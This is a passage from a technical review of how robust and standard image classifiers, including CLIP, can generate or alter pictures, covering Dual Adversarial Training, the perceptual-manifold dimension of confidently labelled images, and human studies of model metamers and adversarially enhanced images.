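The picture is finished after 100 steps. A single CLIP model is enough, and the other two improve the result only slightly. But Fort and Whitaker found that the shifts and noise are crucial, and that neither these alterations nor the layers are sufficient alone. The noise also makes this partly a smoothed classifier, like that of Kaur and colleagues, although CLIP was not trained to handle it.

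The layers change which patterns grow fastest, but they do not exclude any picture, since the 224×224 layer alone can represent all of them. For example, a row of four pixels could be the sum of layers of size 1, 2 and 4, enlarged by repeating pixels (ignoring the tanh). If the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), every pixel should become brighter by the same amount. The smallest layer adds up the gradient from all four pixels, so it changes each of them by 4. The middle layer contributes 2 and the largest contributes 1, for a total of 7. If the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) instead, its entries cancel in the two smaller layers and each pixel changes by only 1, so the coarse pattern grows seven times as fast as the fine one.

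In general, if A_r is the matrix that enlarges layer r, a step changes the picture in proportion to

( Σ_r A_r A_rᵀ ) J(x)ᵀ u

instead of J(x)ᵀu, apart from the effects of the tanh and of normalising the representation. Unlike adversarial training, this method keeps the standard network's J(x) and multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix that favours coarse patterns.

### How good are the pictures?

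Fort and Whitaker show recognisable volcanoes, city scenes and national flags, as well as photographs reconstructed from CLIP representations with only 512 entries. In one comparison, changing the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern, using altered copies and several models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a coherent image. For many of the pictures they also used extra prompts, for example steering away from "Optical Character Recognition" because the caption otherwise tends to appear as text in the picture.

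They also measured how the power in a generated picture is spread over spatial frequencies. In natural photographs it falls roughly as 1/f², so patterns twice as fine have a quarter of the power. The generated picture had nearly the same slope. This is weak evidence of realism, because random noise can have a 1/f² spectrum without showing any object. The layers also favour coarse patterns from the start, so we can infer little from the spectrum about what CLIP has learned.

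D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues later measured image quality with FID in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (2026), using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their method also leaves CLIP unmodified. It represents the picture as a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and it adjusts coarse frequencies before fine ones. They compared it with an earlier method that changes the pixels directly, from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* by Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues.

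Ganz and Elad made CLIP itself robust. For CLIPAG, they briefly trained its image network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, and left its text network unchanged. They then changed an image's pixels to match a caption, averaging over randomly cropped and altered copies. In a follow-up, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), they also generated pictures during training and trained the network to give them a higher energy than real ones, where energy is minus the similarity to the caption. This version needs only 50 steps and no such copies.

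| Method | CLIP network | Training added | How the picture changes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Whitaker | ViT | None | Layers, altered copies | 161.8 |
| Kazemi and colleagues | ViT | None | Pixels directly | 140.1 |
| Fort and Whitaker | Three ViTs | None | Layers, altered copies | 121.6 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues | ViT | None | Coarse to fine, with retrieved images | 72.5 |
| CLIPAG, 2023 | ViT | Adversarial | Pixels, altered copies | 42.3 |
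| CLIPAG, retrained 2024 | ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | Pixels only | 82.0 |
| CLIPAG, retrained 2024 | ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | Pixels, altered copies | 47.6 |
| Energy-based CLIP, 2024 | ViT | Adversarial and energy | Pixels only | 68.3 |
| Energy-based CLIP, 2024 | ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial and energy | Pixels only | 26.7 |

Small differences in this table mean little. D'Orazio and colleagues used 10,000 captions and Ganz and Elad used 30,000, and smaller samples tend to raise FID. FID also penalises recognisable pictures that don't look like everyday photographs, and many of Fort and Whitaker's pictures are of this kind.

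Changing the form of the picture lets a standard network produce recognisable images, but they remain far from photographs. A robust network does better with much less help. Adversarial training alone isn't sufficient either, since using altered copies lowered CLIPAG's FID from 82.0 to 47.6. Ganz and Elad take this as a sign that CLIPAG's gradients are not informative enough by themselves.

### Does the standard network already contain the concepts?

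Fort and Whitaker infer that standard networks already contain the information needed to generate images of what they recognise. On this view, robust training mainly makes that information accessible through plain gradient steps.

The best support comes from the way some researchers make CLIP robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* uses a training method called FARE, whose objective is

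min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖R_orig(x) − R(x + δ)‖₂² ]

R_orig is the representation in the original, standard CLIP model. The objective uses no labels or captions, and only trains the new model to give an attacked photograph the same representation that the original model gives the unaltered one. After two passes through ImageNet, plain gradient steps toward a caption produced recognisable features of famous paintings and public figures, while the same steps on the original model mostly produced noise. ImageNet has no classes for such subjects, so knowledge of them must have come almost entirely from the original model.

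One objection is that the layered form is itself a prior about images, as Fort and Whitaker call it, so the picture no longer depends on the model alone. The same applies to regularized feature visualization. How serious this is depends on what the prior could have supplied. A preference for coarse patterns can explain smooth colours and a natural spectrum, but the white cross on a red field for the caption "the flag of Switzerland" must come from CLIP. It is less clear that the content comes from the model in the method of D'Orazio and colleagues, which starts from a blurred picture whose caption resembles the prompt and pulls the result toward the representations of similar photographs. Some of the content may come from those pictures.

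Even when the content comes from the network, the picture may not show what the network responds to most. The robust CLIP researchers reconstructed photographs from their representations and scored each result by its cosine similarity to the original. Under standard CLIP, its own noisy reconstructions scored 0.99, while the recognisable ones from the FARE-trained network scored only 0.70. Part of this gap is expected, because only the noisy pictures had been optimised for standard CLIP. Still, an unrecognisable picture can score higher than a recognisable one. The layered form selects a recognisable picture from the many that score highly.

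The inference also applies less widely than Fort and Whitaker suggest when they write that the seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models. CLIP learned from at least hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so its success is weak evidence about a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. They also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad generators, for no obvious reason. Their method follows the direction of a whole caption, which combines many coordinates, so it doesn't test whether any single coordinate of a standard network represents something a person could name.

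## How good are the samples, and when does the movement fail?

Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable images in 2019, but their FID of 36.0 was far worse than that of a dedicated generator. By 2026, adding an extra training loss had closed most of this gap. In the same year, another group started from pure noise and took gradient steps towards a chosen class in 18 classifiers, most of them robust. The classifiers assigned high confidence to the chosen class, but nearly all the resulting pictures still looked like noise.

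### Raising the energy of bad samples

Adversarial training uses only photographs and slightly altered copies of them. The classifier never trains on the pictures that longer walks produce, so it can still give a badly distorted picture a high class score. Yin and colleagues address this with Dual Adversarial Training, which generates such pictures during training and lowers their scores.

They start from a classifier that is already robust. Each further update of the weights has three parts:

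1. Carry out the usual adversarial training on a labelled photograph.
2. Take a photograph from an unrelated collection, draw a class at random, and take up to T gradient steps that raise the score of that class, with no limit on the distance.
3. Lower the energy of an unaltered training photograph, and raise the energy of the picture from part 2.

The energy E(x) is the marginal energy, which depends on the overall level of the class scores. Part 3 reduces the average of

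−log σ(−E(x_real)) − log( 1 − σ(−E(x_gen)) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The value σ(−E(x)) serves as an estimate of the probability that x is a real photograph. The arrangement resembles a GAN in which the classifier is the discriminator and gradient steps through the same classifier replace the generator.

The function σ also limits how far the energies drift. Each update raises the energy E of a generated picture with a weight of σ(−E). The weight is 0.993 at an energy of −5 but only 0.007 at 5, so training barely raises energies that are already high. In the earlier energy-based training of Grathwohl and colleagues, the weight was always 1, so energies could grow without limit, which made training unstable.

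The robust classification loss in part 1 also contributes to stability. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary classification loss, the gradients of the class scores grew by orders of magnitude late in training, whereas they stayed bounded with the robust loss.

In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the paper, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideal network trained on this objective would give every realistic picture the same marginal energy, 0. The energy could then be used to tell which pictures are possible, but not which are common. The proof assumes that the gradient steps always reach the lowest energy. In practice they stop well before that, and different seeds lead to different pictures.

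### Sample quality on ImageNet

Yin and colleagues generate a picture by taking a photograph from Open Images, a large public collection, and raising the score of the chosen class. They exclude photographs whose labels overlap with an ImageNet class. With ConvNeXt-L, this takes 36 steps of size 8. The table compares three networks before and after the extra training, at 256 by 256 pixels. WRN-50-4 is a ResNet with wider layers. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0.

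| Network | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Robust only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 | 286.2 |
| ResNet-50 | With energy loss, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 | 322.7 |
| ResNet-50 | With energy loss, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 | 319.3 |
| WRN-50-4 | Robust only | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 | 260.2 |
| WRN-50-4 | With energy loss, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 | 341.0 |
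| WRN-50-4 | With energy loss, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 | 358.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Robust only (ℓ∞) | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 | 27.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | With energy loss, T = 110 | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 | 310.2 |

The classifier's best FID is 3.29. This is about the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, which generates images from coarse to fine, and slightly better than the 3.60 of LDM-4-G, a diffusion model. The classifier has fewer parameters than either. Larger generators do better, and VAR-d30-re, which has ten times as many parameters as the classifier, reaches 1.73.

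These figures are slightly too favorable because Yin and colleagues kept the version of each network that had the best FID during training, but this selection can't explain such a large improvement. Five separate runs of the first ResNet-50 setting gave almost the same FID, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Yin and colleagues chose the number of gradient steps by grid search, and for the robust-only ConvNeXt-L they list zero. That model's samples are therefore the unmodified seeds, and its FID of 44.46 compares Open Images photographs with ImageNet photographs. Presumably every other number of steps in the search gave a worse score, but the paper does not report those scores. All the ImageNet walks used steps of size 8, so smaller steps might have helped.

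That row is also a baseline for the other networks, which used the same source of seeds. Walking with the robust-only WRN-50-4 raised the Inception Score from 27 to 260 but improved FID only from 44.46 to 37.33, so the pictures became much easier to label confidently but hardly more realistic. WRN-50-4 classifies better than ResNet-50, with and without an attack, yet its samples were much worse, which shows that a better robust classifier does not always generate better images.

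The energy loss produced much of the improvement on CIFAR-10, where Yin and colleagues tested it separately. Adding it alone lowered FID from 33.04 to 15.35. They then stopped applying strong alterations, such as cutting out patches, to the photographs used in the energy loss, and FID fell to 9.07. Strong alterations help robustness, but they also train the network to treat altered photographs as realistic.

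### What the seed photographs contribute

A seed photograph already has natural colours, smooth surfaces and a plausible background. Yin and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that photograph seeds leave "background residue" in the samples. Part of the realism that FID measures may therefore come from the seed.

How much of the seed can remain depends on the total distance moved. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best FID takes 35 steps of size 0.2, which can change each entry by at most 0.13 if the change is spread evenly, so much of the seed must remain. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L takes 36 steps, which can change each entry by 0.65, enough to replace most of the picture.

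Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network by starting the walks from uniform noise (independent random numbers between 0 and 1) instead of unrelated photographs. The samples were recognisable in every class. Their FID was 11.98, compared with 7.57 for photograph seeds and 14.73 for BigGAN. Photographs therefore help but are not essential, at least for tiny images.

The comparison reflects changes in the training settings as well as the seed. Noise is much further from a realistic picture, so Yin and colleagues raised the step size in training from 0.1 to 0.4 and the maximum number of steps from 50 to 105. They also doubled the number of pictures per update, because the smaller number caused classification to collapse temporarily.

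The method does not need many training photographs. With a ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 unrelated photographs gave an FID of 6.94 and 300,000 gave 6.64. Random cropping made the small set more varied, and without any such alterations its FID rose to 8.00. The robust-only network scored 15.97.

### The price in accuracy

Training with more generating steps improves the samples but makes the classifier worse. The table shows this for both ResNets. WRN-50-4 lost more than 12 points of accuracy to reach its best FID, while ConvNeXt-L lost only 2.5. ConvNeXt-L appears to become more robust because its extra training used ℓ2 attacks instead of ℓ∞ ones. Its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 fell from 59.40% to 51.90%.

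Changing the relative weight of the two losses has a similar but smaller effect. On CIFAR-10, giving the energy loss more weight improved FID from 9.09 to 8.77 but lowered accuracy from 91.88% to 91.16%. Giving it less weight worsened FID and raised accuracy. Yin and colleagues suggest that the energy loss pulls the features toward the unaltered photographs, which helps generation but can weaken robustness.

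Confidence also became less reliable on ImageNet. For WRN-50-4, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 2.66% with robust training only, 20.20% at T = 30 and 34.74% at T = 65. On CIFAR-10, however, the error fell from 3.39% to 1.73%.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, approached the same conflict by measuring energies first. They found that energy-based training brings the energies of photographs and generated pictures together, much as adversarial training does for photographs and attacked photographs. Their method, EB-JDAT, aims to align all three. Besides a loss for generated pictures, it includes the objective

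min over θ of the average of max over x̃ near x of [ E(x̃) − E(x) ]

The attack looks for a nearby picture x̃ with much higher energy than the photograph x, and the weight update then reduces the difference in energy.

On CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT reached 90.39% accuracy, 66.30% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and an FID of 27.42. Its samples are considerably worse than those of Yin and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also tested another version of the method with parts of the objective removed. With robust classification alone, FID was 173.53. Adding only the objective above lowered it to 42.57, and adding the loss for generated pictures as well lowered it to 39.67. Smoothing the energy close to real photographs thus accounted for nearly all of the gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain because training with robust classification alone collapsed at pass 41 of the planned 100.

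### Better counterfactuals

Counterfactuals are pictures changed just enough to receive a different label, as when Zaher and colleagues turned a cat into a dog. Yin and colleagues made counterfactuals by taking gradient steps from training photographs toward another class, then measured the FID between the results and real photographs of that class.

RATIO, a 2020 method that combines adversarial training with a penalty on confident answers for unrelated pictures, reached a confidence of 0.89 in the new class after a change of size 8, with an FID of 43.18. Dual Adversarial Training reached similar confidence after a change of size 4, with a better FID of 25.53. Comparing the methods at similar confidence is fairer, because otherwise one might look better only because it had changed the pictures less decisively. The smaller change is an advantage, but it also preserves more of the original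 photograph, which may explain some of the difference in FID.

In an ImageNet example, the network gave a photograph of a bullfrog only a 3% probability of being a bullfrog and a 7% probability of being a common iguana. A change of size 30 could raise the bullfrog probability to 82%, and a different change of the same size could raise the iguana probability to 93%. The two edited pictures show which features the network uses to recognize each animal.

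### Using a robust classifier to guide a generator

Another way to get realistic pictures is to generate them with a dedicated model and use a robust classifier only to guide it. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, adding the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for a chosen class steers the picture toward that class.

Yin and colleagues describe how DVCE, a 2022 method, uses such guidance to explain a standard classifier. The standard classifier's own gradient is too noisy for guidance, and a robust classifier's gradient might explain the robust classifier instead. DVCE therefore projects the robust gradient onto a cone around the standard one, which limits the angle between them. DVCE needs a diffusion model, a second classifier and careful tuning, whereas a network trained with Dual Adversarial Training can make counterfactuals with its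 own gradients.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust classifier to correct a generator's mistakes. The generator is a flow model, which turns a noise image into a finished picture by following a learned velocity. The velocity is never perfect, so the finished pictures differ slightly from the real data.

Suppose the noise is at 0, the real data are at 10, and the learned flow moves everything by only 9. A sample that starts at 0 passes through 4.5 halfway and ends at 9. If the same flow is run backward from the real data, it passes through 5.5 halfway and ends at 1. Shifting a sample from 4.5 to 5.5 at the halfway point therefore makes it end at 10, even though the flow has not improved.

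Bojan and colleagues train a classifier to tell the forward halfway points from the backward ones. They train it adversarially to keep its gradients stable and meaningful, and use the gradient of its log-probability for "backward" as the correction. They report that these corrections lower FID on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. The flow model still does most of the image generation, but adversarial training gives useful gradients for a distinction unrelated to object classes.

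### Starting from uniform noise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked what else robust classifiers label with confidence. For each class c, they studied the set of all pictures with

p(c | x) > 0.9

and called it the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample from it, they drew uniform noise, took gradient steps that raised log p(c | x), clipped every entry to the range from 0 to 1, and stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90%. They did this for 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, with up to a million samples per class.

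They summarised each collection of samples by its participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the pictures vary in. If λ_j is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction, then

participation ratio = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

With variances of 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. With variances of 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance lies in one direction. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 entries, so the ratio can be at most 3,072.

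The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of images varies in. It is about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard network, the confidently labelled pictures had a ratio of about 3,060, so they varied almost equally in every possible direction. More robust networks had lower ratios, but the lowest average was still about 250. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 24 dimensions for photographs, about 150 for the most robust networks and at least 500 for the standard one.

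Salvatore and colleagues show samples for all ten classes from four of the networks. The attack here is ℓ∞ with a budget of 8/255.

| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | None |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 307 and 289 for the recognisable classes | Dog, horse |
| 71.07% | 140, 133 and 80 for the recognisable classes | Horse, dog, deer |

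Recognisable pictures appeared only for the classes with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks. Even in these samples, power fell less steeply with spatial frequency than it does in photographs, and overall power was too high. The samples' main directions of variation matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

### What the dimension can and cannot explain

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class is so large. If the pictures it confidently labels "cat" fill almost the whole image space, any picture has one of them nearby.

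They illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions. A random point differs from the ellipsoid's centre by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in the other D − d directions, so these alone contribute an average of (D − d)/6 to the squared distance between the point and the ellipsoid. With D = 3,072, that squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid that extends in few directions to about 50 for one that extends in all of them.

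The real networks showed the same trend. Walks from noise covered a squared distance of about 600 in the networks with the lowest ratios and close to 0 in those with the highest. Walks from photographs covered slightly shorter distances, which rose and fell with those from noise. This agrees with the theory but does not show that a high dimension causes the weakness, because the networks also differed in architecture, training data and method.

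The participation ratio also depends on how the samples are drawn. In a standard network, a walk needs to move so little that it ends at almost the same noise it started from, and uniform noise already has a ratio of 3,072. A high ratio also doesn't rule out recognisable pictures. If every sample showed the same clear horse with independent noise added, only the noise would vary, and the ratio would again be close to 3,072. The published samples are therefore important evidence too, and most of them look like noise.

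### ImageNet and CLIP

The pattern on ImageNet was similar. Salvatore and colleagues lowered the required confidence to 80% and used nine classes, because sampling images this large takes a lot of computation. For a standard ResNet-50, the confidently labelled pictures had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. More robust networks again had lower ratios. Samples from these networks contained distinct textures, parts of objects and patches of consistent colour, while samples from non-robust networks looked like fine-grained noise.

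CLIP has no fixed classes, so here the set contains all images whose representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption's representation. This threshold is strict, since a photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 with "an image of a cat" and white noise scores about 0.25. The samples had a participation ratio above 135,000 and looked like noise. Replacing the caption with a meaningless string of letters gave almost the same ratio.

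This is compatible with the recognisable pictures that Fort, one of the three researchers, earlier generated with standard CLIP models. The layered method favours such pictures, even if most high-scoring images are noise.

### Why one search finds pictures and another finds noise

Robust classifiers can thus produce good class images in some experiments and, in others, noise that they classify with high confidence. The experiments differ in at least four ways, and researchers have tested some of these differences more than others.

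| Difference | Experiments that produce class images | Salvatore and colleagues | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Photographs, or noise fitted to the class | Uniform noise | In part |
| Norm in training | Mostly ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Only together with the energy loss |
| End of the walk | Fixed number of steps | 90% confidence | Not from noise |
| Training loss | Robust classification, sometimes with an energy loss | Robust classification | Yes |

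The choice of seed can greatly affect sample quality. Jiang and colleagues compared two results for a robust CIFAR-10 classifier by Mirza and colleagues. The FID, for which lower is better, was 30.74 with seeds built from the principal components of the training pictures and 177.92 with seeds from a different distribution fitted to the training data. The first figure comes from the classifier's original paper, so other sampling settings may have differed too.

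Uniform noise may be a hard place to start because it is so far from a clean image. On CIFAR-10, a uniform noise image lies at a distance of about 16 from plain gray, so a walk must cover roughly that distance just to remove the noise, while the walks Yin and colleagues took from photographs cover at most 7. Engstrom and colleagues did, however, obtain recognisable features and reconstructions from noise with ℓ2-trained networks. The most direct test would be to run walks from photographs on the 18 networks and look at the resulting images. Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs in one experiment but reported only how far the pictures moved.

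The best evidence on how the norm affects samples comes from two versions of ConvNeXt-L that Yin and colleagues trained with the energy loss. The ℓ2 version had an FID of 3.29 and the ℓ∞ version 4.11, so a model trained with ℓ∞ can produce good samples. But the ℓ∞ pictures looked grainy, with scattered bright pixels. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by the full amount independently, whereas an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes. Each version used its own norm for both training and sampling, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the grain. Sampling also started from photographs, and the grain might be worse if it started from noise.

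Where the walk stops may affect the quality of the picture, because a classifier can become confident before the picture is clear. Salvatore and colleagues stop at the first picture classified with more than 90% confidence, which may still contain most of the original noise. Further steps might remove the noise or only raise the confidence. But 90% is already a demanding threshold, since robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly. When the walk starts from a photograph, more steps are not always better, as the ConvNeXt-L result with zero steps suggests.

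Of these differences, the training loss has the clearest evidence, since adding an energy loss improved the samples in every network that Yin and colleagues tested. The energy loss also addresses a gap in robust classification. A classifier can give a noise image 90% confidence even if all the image's class scores are very low, but the image's marginal energy will then be high. On CIFAR-10, the energy of a network from Dual Adversarial Training ranked a random test photograph as more realistic than a random noise image 99.95% of the time, compared with only 89% for the network's confidence.

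Training with the energy loss can make confidence a worse guide. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, a robust-only network was more confident about the photograph than the noise in 79% of such pairs. After training with the energy loss, this fell to 40%. A network can generate good pictures from photographs and still assign confident labels to noise. Yin and colleagues did not measure the participation ratio of their networks, so it is unknown whether the energy loss shrinks the set of confidently labelled pictures or only helps the walks avoid its worst parts.

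## Do people see the concept that the classifier sees?

A researcher who has just steered a picture toward "dog" is likely to see a dog in it. A fairer test is to show the picture to people who don't know the target class. Crowd workers have judged single coordinates and inverted pictures this way, and several groups have run similar experiments on class directions.

### Changing what people see

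For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo recruited 119 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine animal groups in Restricted ImageNet. Most of the pictures were photographs that the researchers had altered by PGD, using either a standard or a robust ResNet-50.

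The largest changes in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30, ten times the usual limit on changes during training. This is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Random noise of this size hardly affects what people recognise.

In the first experiment, the steps only had to move the photograph away from its correct label. With the robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. With the standard network, the answers barely changed.

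The second experiment is more informative, because people would also change their answers if a picture had merely become hard to read. In this experiment, the steps were aimed at a particular wrong group, and people chose that group about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Steps through the standard network had no such effect, and blending in a photograph from the target group up to the same limit of 30 didn't either.

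The first result changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't require a very brief glimpse. The training budget mattered more, as images made with a network trained with a budget of 1.0 changed people's answers less than those from one trained with 3.0. Raising the budget to 10.0 brought no further gain. Images made with networks trained against ℓ∞ changes were significantly less effective at steering people toward a chosen group.

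People were less sensitive to the changes than robust networks, however. To compare them fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested the altered pictures on a second robust network, trained from a different random start. People typically needed a change about twice as large as this network did for their answers to shift by the same amount.

The method also worked from other starting pictures. People chose the target group 55% of the time when the seed was an arbitrary picture from the internet, and 70% when it was uniform noise. Uniform noise at this picture size lies about 112 from plain gray, so a change of 30 must leave most of the noise in place. But with only nine answers to choose from, a faint outline can be enough to make "fish" the best guess. The 70% figure may therefore be compatible with the meaningless samples that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from noise. Gaziv and colleagues also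 report that the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some groups.

They also tried nine animal classes from another collection, without training a new classifier. They averaged the robust network's representations of 60 photographs from each class, then changed pictures so that their representations moved toward that average. People still tended to choose the intended class, though less often than before. The effect therefore doesn't require a class direction from the network's final layer.

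### Exaggerating the right features

The same gradient can point toward the correct class. In that case it should make a photograph easier to recognise, if the features it strengthens are ones that people use. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tested this by solving

x′ = x + argmax over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of [ s_y(x + δ) − (α/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} s_k(x + δ) ]

where y is the correct class, K is the number of classes, and α sets how strongly the steps also lower the scores of the other classes.

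The test with familiar animals used an α of 0. Sixty-two people saw each picture for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They were right 75% of the time on the original photographs and 84% of the time on photographs enhanced with a budget of 20. Accuracy improved most on difficult photographs. Three ordinary tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more than the enhancement did.

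A harder test is whether enhanced pictures can teach people categories they have never seen. Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. In most of the experiments, the categories were given random Greek names. Participants saw 128 training pictures with feedback, then 40 unaltered test pictures without feedback. During the first three quarters of training, the pictures were enhanced using a robust network fine-tuned for the task, and easier pictures were shown first. The enhancement budget started at 8 and halved after every block of 16 pictures. Ease was measured by the network's score for the correct class.

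The table shows test accuracy and training time for the two tasks in which Talbot and colleagues also tested each kind of help separately. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Training pictures | Moths | Minutes | Skin lesions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
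| Easy ones first | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Easy ones, in shuffled order | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| Enhanced and easy ones first | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

With both kinds of help, the margin above guessing grew by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. Training took 20% to 23% less time, even though everyone saw the same number of pictures.

The second row gives the best evidence about the gradients, because these participants saw enhanced pictures without any special selection and did better on unaltered photographs afterwards. The robust network must have strengthened features that distinguish the classes and that people can learn to notice. In one moth species, for example, it enlarged the spots on the wings. It may also have removed distractions, as in a photograph where it blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind an antelope.

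Showing people easy photographs in a random order helped about as much, though, and combining both methods did not make people significantly more accurate than the better single methods did. Strong enhancement can also hide real variety. At high budgets, benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. Most of the skin photographs show pale skin, so Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement might teach people to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin.

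### When an attack changes the object

If small image changes computed with a robust network can change what people see, some successful attacks on such networks may not be mistakes by the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy, a record at the time, under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The other 2,629 attacked test pictures fooled it.

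Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can label images, classified all 2,629 pictures. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Of the pictures, 1,902 were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

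People chose the same wrong answer as the network for about one in nine of the pictures that fooled it. Nearly three quarters of these pictures still showed the original object well enough to count as valid, so most of the remaining errors come from the network rather than the pictures.

The researchers also estimated that people would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label every picture the network got right. This is close to the level at which the researchers' scaling curves predict that robust accuracy will stop improving. The agreement is suggestive, but the human estimate is based on three raters, all members of the team, and on pictures only 32 pixels wide. Excluding the invalid pictures raised the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

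### Pictures that only the network finds equivalent

These experiments make limited changes to photographs. Another approach is to find very different pictures that a network treats as equivalent, and ask whether people recognise the same thing in all of them.

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They applied representation inversion to natural images at several depths of a network, starting from white noise. They kept a result only if its representation matched the original image's far more closely than those of two random images match each other, and if the network gave the result and the original the same label. About 20 people per experiment then sorted the pictures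 into 16 categories.

People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, yet the networks still classified them as accurately as the original images.

Adversarial training made metamers from late layers easier to recognise in all five robust networks the researchers first tested. Training on random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit depends on using worst-case changes. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search for metamers made those from a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did.

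Even so, people recognised metamers from the late layers of every robust network less well than natural images. In Nanda and colleagues' study, workers matched a robust ResNet-50's inversions to their targets almost perfectly, but they only had to pick one of three visible targets, which is easier than naming the object with no target in view.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. One blurs its activations before downsampling them, and the other begins with a block modelled on the visual cortex. People found the first network's metamers much easier to recognise. Something in the adversarial training procedure, rather than robustness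 itself, seems to make metamers more recognisable.

Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, and did better with those from robust networks. Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers that people recognised were mostly those that other networks also recognised. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from peculiarities of individual networks, some of which adversarial training removes.

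If that is right, a picture optimised for several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers from late layers of single networks stayed unrecognisable, but switching between networks every few steps of the search could produce natural-looking ones.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for the most extreme pictures that a network would still assign to a class. A metamer search doesn't do this, because it stops once the activations match. The paper's search kept the score of a class nearly constant while changing the activations at an earlier stage as much as possible. Maximizing the change in the pixels altered brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and maximizing it in a deep layer altered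 pose or the number of objects.

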